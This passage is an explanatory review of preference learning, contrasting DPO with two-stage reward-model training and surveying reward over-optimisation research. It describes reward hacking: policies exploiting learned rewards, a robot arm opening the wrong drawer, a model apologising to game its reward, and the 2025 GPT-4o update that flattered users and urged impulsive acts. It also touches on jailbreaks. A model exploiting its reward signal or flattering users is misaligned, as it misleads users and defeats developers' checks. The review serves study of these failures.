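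Swamy and colleagues think the premise that fails is that of matching classes, even though in practice the reward model and the policy often differ only in their last layer. The two networks may be able to express the same functions, but training on limited data favours simple ones, and a simple reward can correspond to a complicated policy. Learning the reward first therefore effectively limits the choice to a smaller set of functions.

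### The controlled comparison

Swamy and colleagues tested the theorem on the Reddit summaries from OpenAI's earlier work, using models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters from the open Pythia family. Both routes used the same human comparisons, the same optimiser (DPO) and the same starting checkpoint, which had already learned to imitate human summaries. They differed only in the pairs of summaries DPO trained on. In the two-stage version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst as if a person had compared them.

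OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the results, and the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds. Two-stage training won by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed about the same with only part of the data. They also ran the second stage on a policy already trained with DPO. The policy improved further without new human judgements, and a second pass of DPO over the original comparisons could not explain the whole gain.

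### Rival explanations

One popular explanation is that a policy learns more from its own answers than from other models' answers. Swamy and colleagues object that a reward model trained on the same old data labels the policy's own answers. With enough computing power, someone could work out the best policy for that reward model without sampling any answers. Their argument is about what is possible in principle, so sampling may still help in practice.

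Another explanation is that DPO fails to keep the policy close to its starting point where comparisons are sparse. The researchers accept that this contributes, but both of their routes used the same penalty for moving away from the starting point. Earlier attempts to add a stronger penalty to DPO had also narrowed the gap without closing it.

Extra samples might also make the search easier without adding information, just as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier even though its solution is already fixed. If so, adding more samples should help further, but the win rate barely changed when the team nearly tripled the number of prompts in the second stage.

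Reward models may benefit more than policies do from varied data. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrow dataset from the starting policy's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. The second stage still improved a policy that DPO had trained, but when it began from the original checkpoint, it only matched DPO. They find the match unsurprising, since the reward model was just relabelling the same kind of sample. But the result fits their own theory poorly, because a simpler reward should have helped here too. We would expect this result if DPO's usual disadvantage comes partly from training on other models' answers.

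Finally, reward models may generalise better to unfamiliar answers. The researchers compared ordinary reward models with rewards calculated from a policy's probabilities. The ordinary ones were better at picking the best of several new summaries, but they were also better on summaries like those in the training data. Better generalisation therefore can't be the whole explanation, which leaves the question of why the reward was easier to learn.

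### The generation-verification gap

The remaining explanation is that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. Researchers call this a generation-verification gap. Swamy and colleagues illustrate it with a maze. Learning a reward only requires seeing that routes which reach the exit without crossing a wall beat all the others, whereas learning the policy directly requires data that show the best direction in every cell.

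Something similar happens with text because a policy writes one word at a time. Suppose an answer has two words, each with two options, and only "A C" earns a reward of 1. The other three possible answers earn 0. A reward model has only to recognise "A C". A policy has to choose the first word before anything has earned a reward, so it needs a value that covers every possible ending:

value of starting with A = log(e¹ + e⁰) = 1.31

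value of starting with B = log(e⁰ + e⁰) = 0.69

With β at 1 and a uniform starting policy, the trained policy should begin with A 65% of the time. In a 50-word summary, the value of an early word depends on an enormous number of possible endings. DPO has to learn these values from the comparisons, whereas two-stage training learns the reward first and computes the values in the second stage. The first stage thus narrows the search to policies that are best for some simple reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the second stage loses nothing, the result is the policy in this smaller set that best fits the data.

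If judging summaries is simple, a small reward model should be enough. In one set of experiments, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one of the same size. A much larger one was not visibly better, though in other experiments judges larger than the policy still help.

The hypothesis also predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is as complicated as writing. The researchers tested this in two ways. First, they asked for two-word summaries, which need almost no planning, and the second stage added only about one percentage point. Then they replaced human preference with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the same order. Scoring a summary this way requires the reference for each post, and a model that had the reference could simply copy it. The second stage gave no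 improvement, even though another pass of DPO raised the score slightly, which shows there was still room to improve.

These are the best tests in the paper because the hypothesis could have failed them, but they don't fully separate it from other explanations. A reward model has no access to the reference summary for a post outside its training data, so any theory in which the second stage depends on an accurate reward would predict the ROUGE-L result. The constant gap across dataset sizes is also weaker support than it seems, because the hypothesis predicts that the gap will vanish with unlimited data. Swamy and colleagues have to assume that their dataset was still far too small for that.

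### Judging without learning to produce

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, also found that rewards derived from a policy tend to be less accurate, but they dispute that this is because good answers are hard to produce. DPO scores an answer by how much its probability has risen since the start of training. Suppose a policy gives a correct answer once in a million attempts. If training multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 2.7 and hardly changes the others, the scores will separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, even though the policy will still be correct fewer than three times in a million.

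One experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. They are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. A policy with one billion parameters learned to tell correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model, but the policy didn't produce any correct routes.

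Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to wording instead. They trained both kinds of reward to prefer answers that agreed with a statement, then rephrased the answers. The ordinary reward models stayed at 100% accuracy, while the policy-based ones fell to about 2%, ranking nearly every pair the wrong way round. Their analysis suggests this is because a policy-based reward depends on the particular words, whereas an ordinary reward model scores the network's internal summary of the whole answer, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings. When the subject changed, for example from chat to mathematics or code, the policy-based rewards did as well as the ordinary ones or better.

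This is a serious objection to one part of the argument. A policy doesn't have to learn to produce good answers before it can judge them, so the difficulty of producing them can't by itself explain why it judges less well. Two-word summaries also leave little room for rephrasing, so that test may not separate the two explanations. However, the Hamiltonian experiment also shows that a policy can fit the comparisons almost perfectly and still be useless at the task, which is a reason not to treat accuracy on comparisons as the goal.

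In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) measured how much a separate reward model helps when the policy isn't trained on fresh samples of its own answers. They trained a reward model on the original comparisons and used its predicted probabilities to soften the labels for DPO. This raised the average win rate, as judged by a gold reward model, from 63.3% to 68.0%. Three rounds of two-stage training reached 72.7%, so the separate reward model accounted for about half the gap between 63.3% and 72.7%.

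They also trained both kinds of reward model on randomly flipped labels. The policy-based one memorised the labels, while the ordinary one did no better than chance. This supports the idea that an ordinary reward model is restricted to simpler functions. But the restriction comes partly from how the model computes its score, and would exist even on tasks where judging an answer is no easier than producing one.

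### When each route should win

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when a network cannot express what it needs to. With unlimited data and exact optimisation, the outcomes are:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the best behaviour | Both routes are equally good | DPO is at least as good |
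| Policy cannot | Two-stage training is at least as good | Either can win |

Small experiments with GPT-2, in which the researchers weakened the networks by freezing parts of them, were consistent with this pattern. Their theory also quantifies the benefit of a simple reward for a two-word task. If the reward depends on only k of d features, its estimation error after n comparisons can shrink like k·log(d)/n, while DPO's shrinks like d/n. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, the numerators are about 69 and 1,000 (ignoring constants). DPO needs more data because the value of a first word combines the reward with everything the starting policy might write next, so that value no longer depends on just a few features.

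Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show how a policy that cannot express the best behaviour can get worse under DPO even with perfect data. Three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single adjustable number θ, and its probabilities are proportional to

e^θ, e^(−θ), 1

At θ = 0 the model chooses uniformly and earns an average reward of 2. Now suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers. Raters prefer the first, so DPO raises θ to match their choices, which makes the second answer, the best of the three, less likely. With β at 1, θ ends up close to 1 and the average reward falls to about 1.85. Two-stage training can learn all three rewards if enough comparisons include the second answer. It then moves θ to about −1, which raises the average reward to about 2.42. DPO does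 worse because it uses the single number θ both to fit the raters' choices and to set the model's behaviour.

Results with larger models are mixed. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that GRPO performed about as well as a version of DPO that keeps sampling from the current policy, and that both performed much better than ordinary DPO. Sampling from a slightly outdated policy worked nearly as well. However, the argument about information loss doesn't apply to some of the tasks, because a program could check the answers, and each check adds new information.

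*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that neither direct nor two-stage methods were consistently better. The experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter model on one collection of human preferences and one of AI preferences. On the human collection, three direct methods beat the starting model in 83.0% to 84.5% of comparisons, and four two-stage methods beat it in 80.9% to 84.6%. DPO, a direct method, did better while the model was still close to its starting point. As the model moved further away, it kept getting better at predicting people's choices, but its answers got worse.

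He and colleagues then combined DPO with training on the policy's own answers, scored by its implied reward. This reached 87.8%, higher than every other method they tried. It used fresh samples but no separate reward model, so a simpler reward model can't be the only source of improvement. The evidence fits a combination of causes better than it fits Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis alone.

### Where judging is as hard as producing

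If the hypothesis is right, two-stage training should lose this particular advantage on tasks where judging is no easier than producing. How common such tasks are depends partly on the kind of judging. *The Future of Facts* (2026) separates recognising a fact from recalling it, checking a computation from carrying it out, and recognising good writing from producing it. Even if judging is easier than producing in one of these cases, it may not be in another.

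Even in mathematics, the evidence that judging is easier than solving is mixed. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to very difficult problems and judged steps correctly more often than they had written correct steps. A model that approved every step would score the same on both measures, so the models must have caught some errors. But on two common benchmarks, *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that judging an answer without seeing the correct one was almost as hard as answering, and that smaller models were worse at judging.

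A judge may also miss the kinds of mistakes that the policy makes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked wrong answers to questions about medical images, without knowing which model had written them. For all six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high for their own answers as for other models', after adjustment for how lenient each model was and how convincing each error was. A reward model built from the same language model as the policy, as the equivalence theorem more or less assumes, could therefore miss some of the mistakes that the second stage most needs to correct.

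Zhang and colleagues flipped some of the labels to test the effect of a poor reward model. With 30% flipped, two-stage training still had a higher average win rate than DPO (54.4% against 49.1%). With 45% flipped, the labels were close to random and DPO did better, winning 52.1% of comparisons with the model it started from. Two-stage training won 24.4% after one round, and this fell to 16.8% after three because each round trained the policy further on the reward model's mistakes.

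## When a higher learned reward means worse behaviour

With almost half the labels flipped, each round of training on the reward model's scores unsurprisingly made the answers worse. Training can also make answers worse when the reward model is good to begin with. The proxy reward and the true reward usually rise together early in training. Over-optimisation begins only when the true reward has peaked and starts to fall, although some researchers also use the word for a plateau. If the proxy reward rises by two points and the true reward by only one, the score exaggerates the improvement, but the training has still helped.

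Over-optimisation resembles overfitting, in which a model improves on its training examples but gets worse on new ones. However, a policy can over-optimise even with an endless supply of new prompts, because the reward model may score its answers highly on every prompt even as they get worse. The reward model may have overfitted to the comparisons it was trained on, and Lambert describes a 2022 experiment that tested for this. The researchers split a set of comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, and trained the policy on the first model's scores. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model no longer appeared on the second. This test can detect errors that come from the particular comparisons in one half, but not a rater bias present in both.

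Over-optimising a learned reward differs from optimising a badly hand-written one. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing agent that scored 20% more than human players on average by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same three targets, without finishing the race. The game counted points correctly, but they were a poor measure of racing well. Nobody can find a flaw in a learned reward by reading its rule, because the rule was never written down. Over-optimisation also differs from tampering with the reward channel, where a system interferes with how its reward reaches it, for example by overwriting the file that stores its score. An over-optimised policy produces answers that the reward model overrates, without altering the model itself.

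### A model in place of the raters

Tracking the true reward through many training runs would require far more human judgements than researchers could afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced the human raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. They used this gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

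One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and that answer's gold score was 0.48. Out of 100 answers, the proxy scored a muddled description of a tornado highest, at 0.90, but that answer's gold score was −0.34. Results for a single prompt vary erratically like this, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

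### The shape of the decline

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. The average gold score R then followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The number α describes how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain. Both depend on the reward model and on the method. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less certain. It implies an infinitely steep rise at d = 0, so it can't be right when d is very small, and the researchers kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well.

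In best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence depends only on the number of answers:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The true reward is then d − 0.2d², which peaks at d = 2.5, where its slope, 1 − 0.4d, is zero. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25, or choosing the best of about 1,400 answers by learned reward. The true reward falls back to its starting level at d = 5.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | True reward |
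|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| about 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

In this example, most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers. Going from 100 answers to 1,400 takes fourteen times as much computation and adds only 0.07. Best-of-n becomes wasteful long before its gains disappear, which would take 200 billion answers, more than anyone would sample.

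Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit. Each update starts from the policy produced by the last one, and without a penalty the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. PPO also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same rise or fall in true reward, so the same KL divergence reflects different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

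They suggest a separate cause for each term in the formulas. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus random noise. Choosing answers with high scores then partly means choosing answers with lucky noise. If both quantities follow a normal distribution and are independent, the share of the proxy's gain that is real is

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

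If the noise has a third of the variance of the true reward, 75% of the gain in the proxy is real. The noise makes the true reward rise more slowly than the proxy, which affects α, but it can never make the true reward fall.

They attribute the fall, and hence the need for β, mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model can learn to favour length without limit, and optimisation then produces answers that are far too long. A few badly overrated answers can outweigh many accurately scored ones once a policy has learned to produce the overrated ones.

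### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave higher gold scores and were harder to over-optimise. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the size of the reward model, while β fell steadily. The formula puts the peak at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

so a small change in β can matter a great deal. With α at 1, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.2 moves the peak from d = 20 to d = 55.

More comparisons helped too, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

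The size of the policy made little difference to how quickly it exploited the reward model's errors. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and improved less, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both policies. The researchers tried only these two sizes, and neither policy was capable enough to manipulate a reward model strategically. They warn that their curves may not hold for policies that can manipulate one.

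The result from Gao and colleagues that most challenges standard practice is that adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold score at a given KL divergence, although it did raise the proxy score. They had set the penalty to zero in their other reinforcement learning runs, and here tried several values. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early, which can still prevent damage if the penalty is set well. They caution that the result may be sensitive to their training settings. Lambert, by contrast, writes that a higher penalty does reduce over-optimisation at a given KL distance.

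None of this tells a developer how far to optimise with a given number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit from a simple model in which every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward. If σ is the standard deviation of those rewards, M the number of comparisons, K the permitted KL divergence and p the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

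σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The reasoning is that M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the best of N normal draws is only about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), increasing it further brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. Under the simplest form of the law, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the achievable gain by only about 40%.

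They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost equally well (99.0% against 99.2%), so the exact form is uncertain, but returns diminish steeply under either. An important limitation is that the theory treats the rewards of different answers as independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about similar ones, whereas reward models are useful because they generalise to answers nobody compared. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy and did not train a new one.

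### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They also found it in IPO and SLiC, two related methods that use different loss functions. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using seven values of β to control how far each policy could move. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

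As the policies moved further from their starting point, their win rates first rose and then fell. The policies that were freest to move away from it did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. They had not yet seen any comparison twice, so repetition cannot explain the decline. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Correcting for length did not remove the problem, so the policies were exploiting more than a preference for long summaries.

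The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well as the formula. The results are therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that the formula's logarithmic term is correct.

Rafailov and colleagues argue that the decline happens because very different policies can fit the same comparisons equally well. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. One rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared either with C. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy treats A and B equally. A policy that gives each of them 50% does this, but so does one that gives them both almost nothing and puts nearly all its probability on C. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved probability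 to sequences absent from the training data.

### Reward models that pass the usual tests

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it predicts the preferred answer in comparisons it was not trained on. This accuracy can be a poor guide to what happens when a policy is trained on the model's scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that on validation tasks, judges that reason in words before giving a verdict consistently beat judges that answer immediately. During policy training, this advantage shrinks and often reverses.

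A policy may exploit a trivial flaw in the reward model. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, describe a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy kept apologising until training collapsed. They present this case as an illustration and do not measure how quickly the apologies spread. In a separate analysis, they sorted a policy's answers by hand into ones that exploited the reward model and ones that did not, then compared the network's internal activations. The average similarity was 0.67 among exploiting answers and 0.75 among normal ones, but only 0.45 between the two groups. Exploitation may therefore be visible in the policy's activations even when the reward model's score does not reveal it.

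Robotics provides a more carefully measured example. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that uses camera frames and an instruction to estimate the probability that the robot succeeded. The researchers trained other policies on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete. They also ran both kinds of policy on a real arm, with 120 attempts for each row below.

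| | Success | Opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Change after training on Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Change after training on the simulator's record | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |
| Real arm, before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Real arm, after training on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Real arm, after training on the simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |

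Robometer scored successful attempts only slightly higher than attempts that opened the wrong drawer. The averages were 0.64 and 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts together. Given one success and one wrong-drawer attempt, it scored the success higher 54% of the time, which is close to chance. It had looked reliable because the rate was 85% when the comparison included all kinds of failure, but most of those failures barely moved anything and were easy to recognise.

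Training with a KL penalty reweights attempts by exp(reward/β), so gentle optimisation makes any kind of outcome that scores above average more common, even if successes score higher. As a rough check, if every attempt scored the average for its kind and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, which is not far from what happened.

If only success matters, this is not over-optimisation, because success went up. But if opening the wrong drawer is as bad as opening the right one is good, the true reward fell slightly. The decline was clearer with a more restricted policy, which could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns that steered the arm. When the researchers trained this policy with GRPO on Robometer's scores, wrong-drawer failures became dominant and success fell in both runs.

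Luo and colleagues used this explanation to predict when training would make a failure more common. Using only the untrained policy's attempts, they checked whether the failures of interest scored higher than the attempts they would replace. In a second task, where the robot had to stack a particular cube, they predicted that training would make it stack the wrong cube more often in one of three arrangements. The rate rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two. Their predictions were correct in all nine main studies, and they made seven of them before training. In simulation, they also repaired the reward by moving objects the instruction did not mention back to their original positions, then rendering the images again and rescoring them. With this reward, wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points.

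### Why a gold model is not a person

The simulator recorded which drawer had moved, but the experiments on language models had no such ground truth. As a substitute for people, Gao and colleagues used a larger reward model built on the same GPT-3 architecture as their proxies, Aouad and colleagues used another reward model, and Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4. If the proxy and the substitute share a weakness, the measured decline will be too small, because both will give high scores to the same bad answers. The measured decline could also be too large. Heavily optimised answers may be as unfamiliar to the gold model as to the proxy, so part of any drop in the gold score could be the gold model's error. On the riddle, the proxy scored a pothole highest of 30,000 answers, and the gold model gave it 0.55, more than it gave the sponge.

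The direction of the effect does not depend on these substitutes, because Stiennon and colleagues saw it with human raters. It is still unknown where the peak lies for people and whether the same formulas would describe their judgements.

Treating a gold model's scores as the true reward also leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what designers want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not capture this second source of over-optimisation. It matters in deployed products, where the users giving feedback may like an answer that is bad for them.

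A well-known case involved GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing an update on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

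OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

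*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the general mechanism. If agreeable answers score above average, optimisation makes them more common. Luo and colleagues credit the paper with this condition, which they also applied to drawers. The mechanism fits OpenAI's account but doesn't confirm it. The company did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the new signal, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. It also did not show that the true reward rose and then fell. The new mix of rewards may have been a worse target from the start, in which case even light training on it would have done harm.

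OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The model generally did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But those user trials measured approval partly through thumbs-up ratings, so they could share the bias of the reward they were meant to check. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because the users had responded well. Afterwards it began adding such a test and committed to blocking releases over concerns like these, even when the measurements looked good.

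## Why a small average error can cause a large loss

The experiments with gold reward models showed that a reward model can predict held-out comparisons well, yet training against it can still make a policy worse. The usual explanation is a selection argument. The reward model is accurate on average over its training data, but training moves the policy towards answers with high scores. High scores are more likely to be overestimates, since an answer can score highly either because it is good or because it is overrated. The trained policy therefore gives answers on which the reward model is less accurate than its average suggests.

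The last premise holds even when errors cancel out overall. Suppose 100 answers are equally good, and the reward model's errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The top-scoring answer will be overrated by about 2.5 points on average, but choosing it does no harm because the other 99 are no better. The three premises therefore imply only that the policy's score will be too high. For the policy to get worse, the overrated answers must also be worse than the ones they replace, and the policy must find them during training.

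### One bad score in 10,000

Suppose a prompt has 10,000 possible answers, all equally likely under the starting policy. Half have a true reward of 1 and half have 0, so the average is 0.50. The reward model scores every answer correctly except one, which has a true reward of 0 but gets a score of 10. Its mean error is 10/10,000, or 0.001.

Under a KL penalty with β = 2, the weight exp(reward/β) is 1.65 for a good answer, 1 for a worthless one and 148 for the overrated one. The average true reward becomes

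(5,000 × 1.65) / (5,000 × 1.65 + 4,999 + 148) = 0.62

At β = 1, the weights are 2.72, 1 and 22,026, and the average is

(5,000 × 2.72) / (5,000 × 2.72 + 4,999 + 22,026) = 0.33

| β | Probability of the overrated answer | True reward | True reward with an exact reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.1% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 54% | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 99.99% | 0.00 | 0.88 |

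The reward model is the same in every row. Lowering β from 2 to 1 multiplies a good answer's weight by 1.65 and the overrated answer's weight by 148.

Ordinary tests would barely detect the error. If raters compare random pairs of answers and choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, the overrated answer appears in about one pair in 5,000, and overrating it raises the average loss from 0.638 to 0.639. A set of 5,000 comparisons has a 37% chance of not including that answer.

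The optimisation method determines which errors are dangerous. Best-of-100 sampling would draw the overrated answer only 1% of the time, so its true reward would be about 0.99. Suppose instead that the reward model gives 100 of the worthless answers a score of 1.1. KL-penalised training at β = 1 still reaches a true reward of 0.72, because these answers barely outscore the good ones. Best-of-100 draws at least one of them 63% of the time and always selects it over a good answer, so its true reward falls to 0.37. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that, for a given average error, the worst-case loss from best-of-n grows at least in proportion to the square root of n.

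### When low training error guarantees low regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask when an accurate reward model guarantees a good policy. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with average error below ε on that distribution leads to a policy with regret below L. A single reward model that breaks this rule makes the distribution unsafe, even if no real training run would produce that model.

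The first theorem is encouraging because it shows that if the data give some probability to every action in every situation, then for any L there is an ε small enough to make the data safe. With such data, the average error can approach zero only if the error approaches zero everywhere. Eventually the learned reward is so close to the true reward that the best policy for the learned reward is nearly the best for the true one.

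The guarantee can require a very small ε, because the bound on ε shrinks with the probability of the rarest action. In the example above, a worthless answer can score highest only if the reward model overrates it by at least 1, which adds at least 0.0001 to the mean error. Any mean error below 0.0001 therefore guarantees that the top-scoring answer is good. But with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰⁰ possible 50-word answers. If they were all equally likely, the same guarantee would require a mean error below 10⁻²⁰⁰.

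In practice developers have to accept some fixed level of error. The second result shows that, for any fixed ε and L, the data are unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and its actions make up a small enough part of the data. The proof constructs a reward model that equals the true reward everywhere except on that policy's actions, which it scores very highly. These actions are too rare to raise the average error much, yet the bad policy is the best one according to the learned reward.

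Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. A harmful answer can be written in many styles, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space. The training data will contain almost no answers like that, so the reward model could score them highly with hardly any increase in its training error.

Collecting more styles may not be enough. If there are enough bad policies with no actions in common, every possible data distribution is unsafe, because the probabilities add up to one and at least one of those policies must be rare in the data. Among 1,000 separate styles of harmful answer, for example, at least one must make up no more than 0.1% of the data. For training without a penalty, the researchers also found an exact test of safety, a set of linear inequalities that the data distribution must satisfy. However, writing these inequalities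 requires knowing the true reward, which the reward model was supposed to estimate.

Regularisation, such as a KL penalty, does not rule out a large loss. With a fixed penalty, even a perfect reward model leaves some regret, so the positive theorem guarantees only that the trained policy will be better than the starting one if the error is low enough. The negative theorem still holds if the worst policy's actions are rare enough in the data, because the penalty for adopting that policy is finite and a high enough score from the reward model can outweigh it.

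Their last theorem covers RLHF itself, with the Bradley-Terry formula, a KL penalty and comparisons sampled from the starting policy. It assumes that the starting policy gives every answer some probability and that every prompt has at least one bad answer that the policy is very unlikely to give. A reward model can then predict raters' choices almost perfectly even though the best policy for it has high regret. As in the 10,000-answer example, a rare answer's score affects the loss only in the few comparisons that include it, but the answer's weight in the trained policy grows exponentially with that score.

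Language models probably meet both conditions. They give at least a tiny probability to almost any text, and most possible answers to a prompt are bad and very improbable. The theorem does not show that ordinary training would produce such a reward model, and Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning usually does better than the worst case. They call their results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use, and suggest them as one possible explanation of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

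### Errors with heavy tails

How well a KL penalty protects against error depends on how often very large errors occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the learned score as the true reward plus an error. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed, meaning they become rarer at least exponentially as they get larger. Heavy-tailed errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential, so enormous ones occasionally occur, as extreme gains and losses do in financial returns.

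With a heavy-tailed error, a policy can raise its average score as much as it likes for almost no penalty. Suppose it gives answers with an error above t a fraction 10/t of the time. This adds roughly 10 or more to its average score. The KL divergence is about

(10/t) · log[(10/t) / P(error > t)]

where P(error > t) is the probability of such an error under the starting policy. The two right-hand columns of the table give the KL divergence for a heavy tail and for an exponential one.

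| t | Share of such answers | P(error > t) = 1/t³ | P(error > t) = exp(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The penalty stays close to 10 with the exponential tail but shrinks towards zero with the heavy tail. In the limit, the policy behaves almost exactly as it did at the start, except for a vanishing share of answers with extremely high scores. Its learned reward grows without limit, but its true reward is no better than before training, provided that the true reward is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the policy ends up no worse than it began.

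They prove that such policies exist but don't show that training finds them. They think that with an ordinary KL penalty, the KL divergence and the score are more likely to both keep growing, in which case the true reward may improve too. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target. The policy can then raise its score only by making its rare overrated answers more extreme, and it may give up quality elsewhere to stay at the target.

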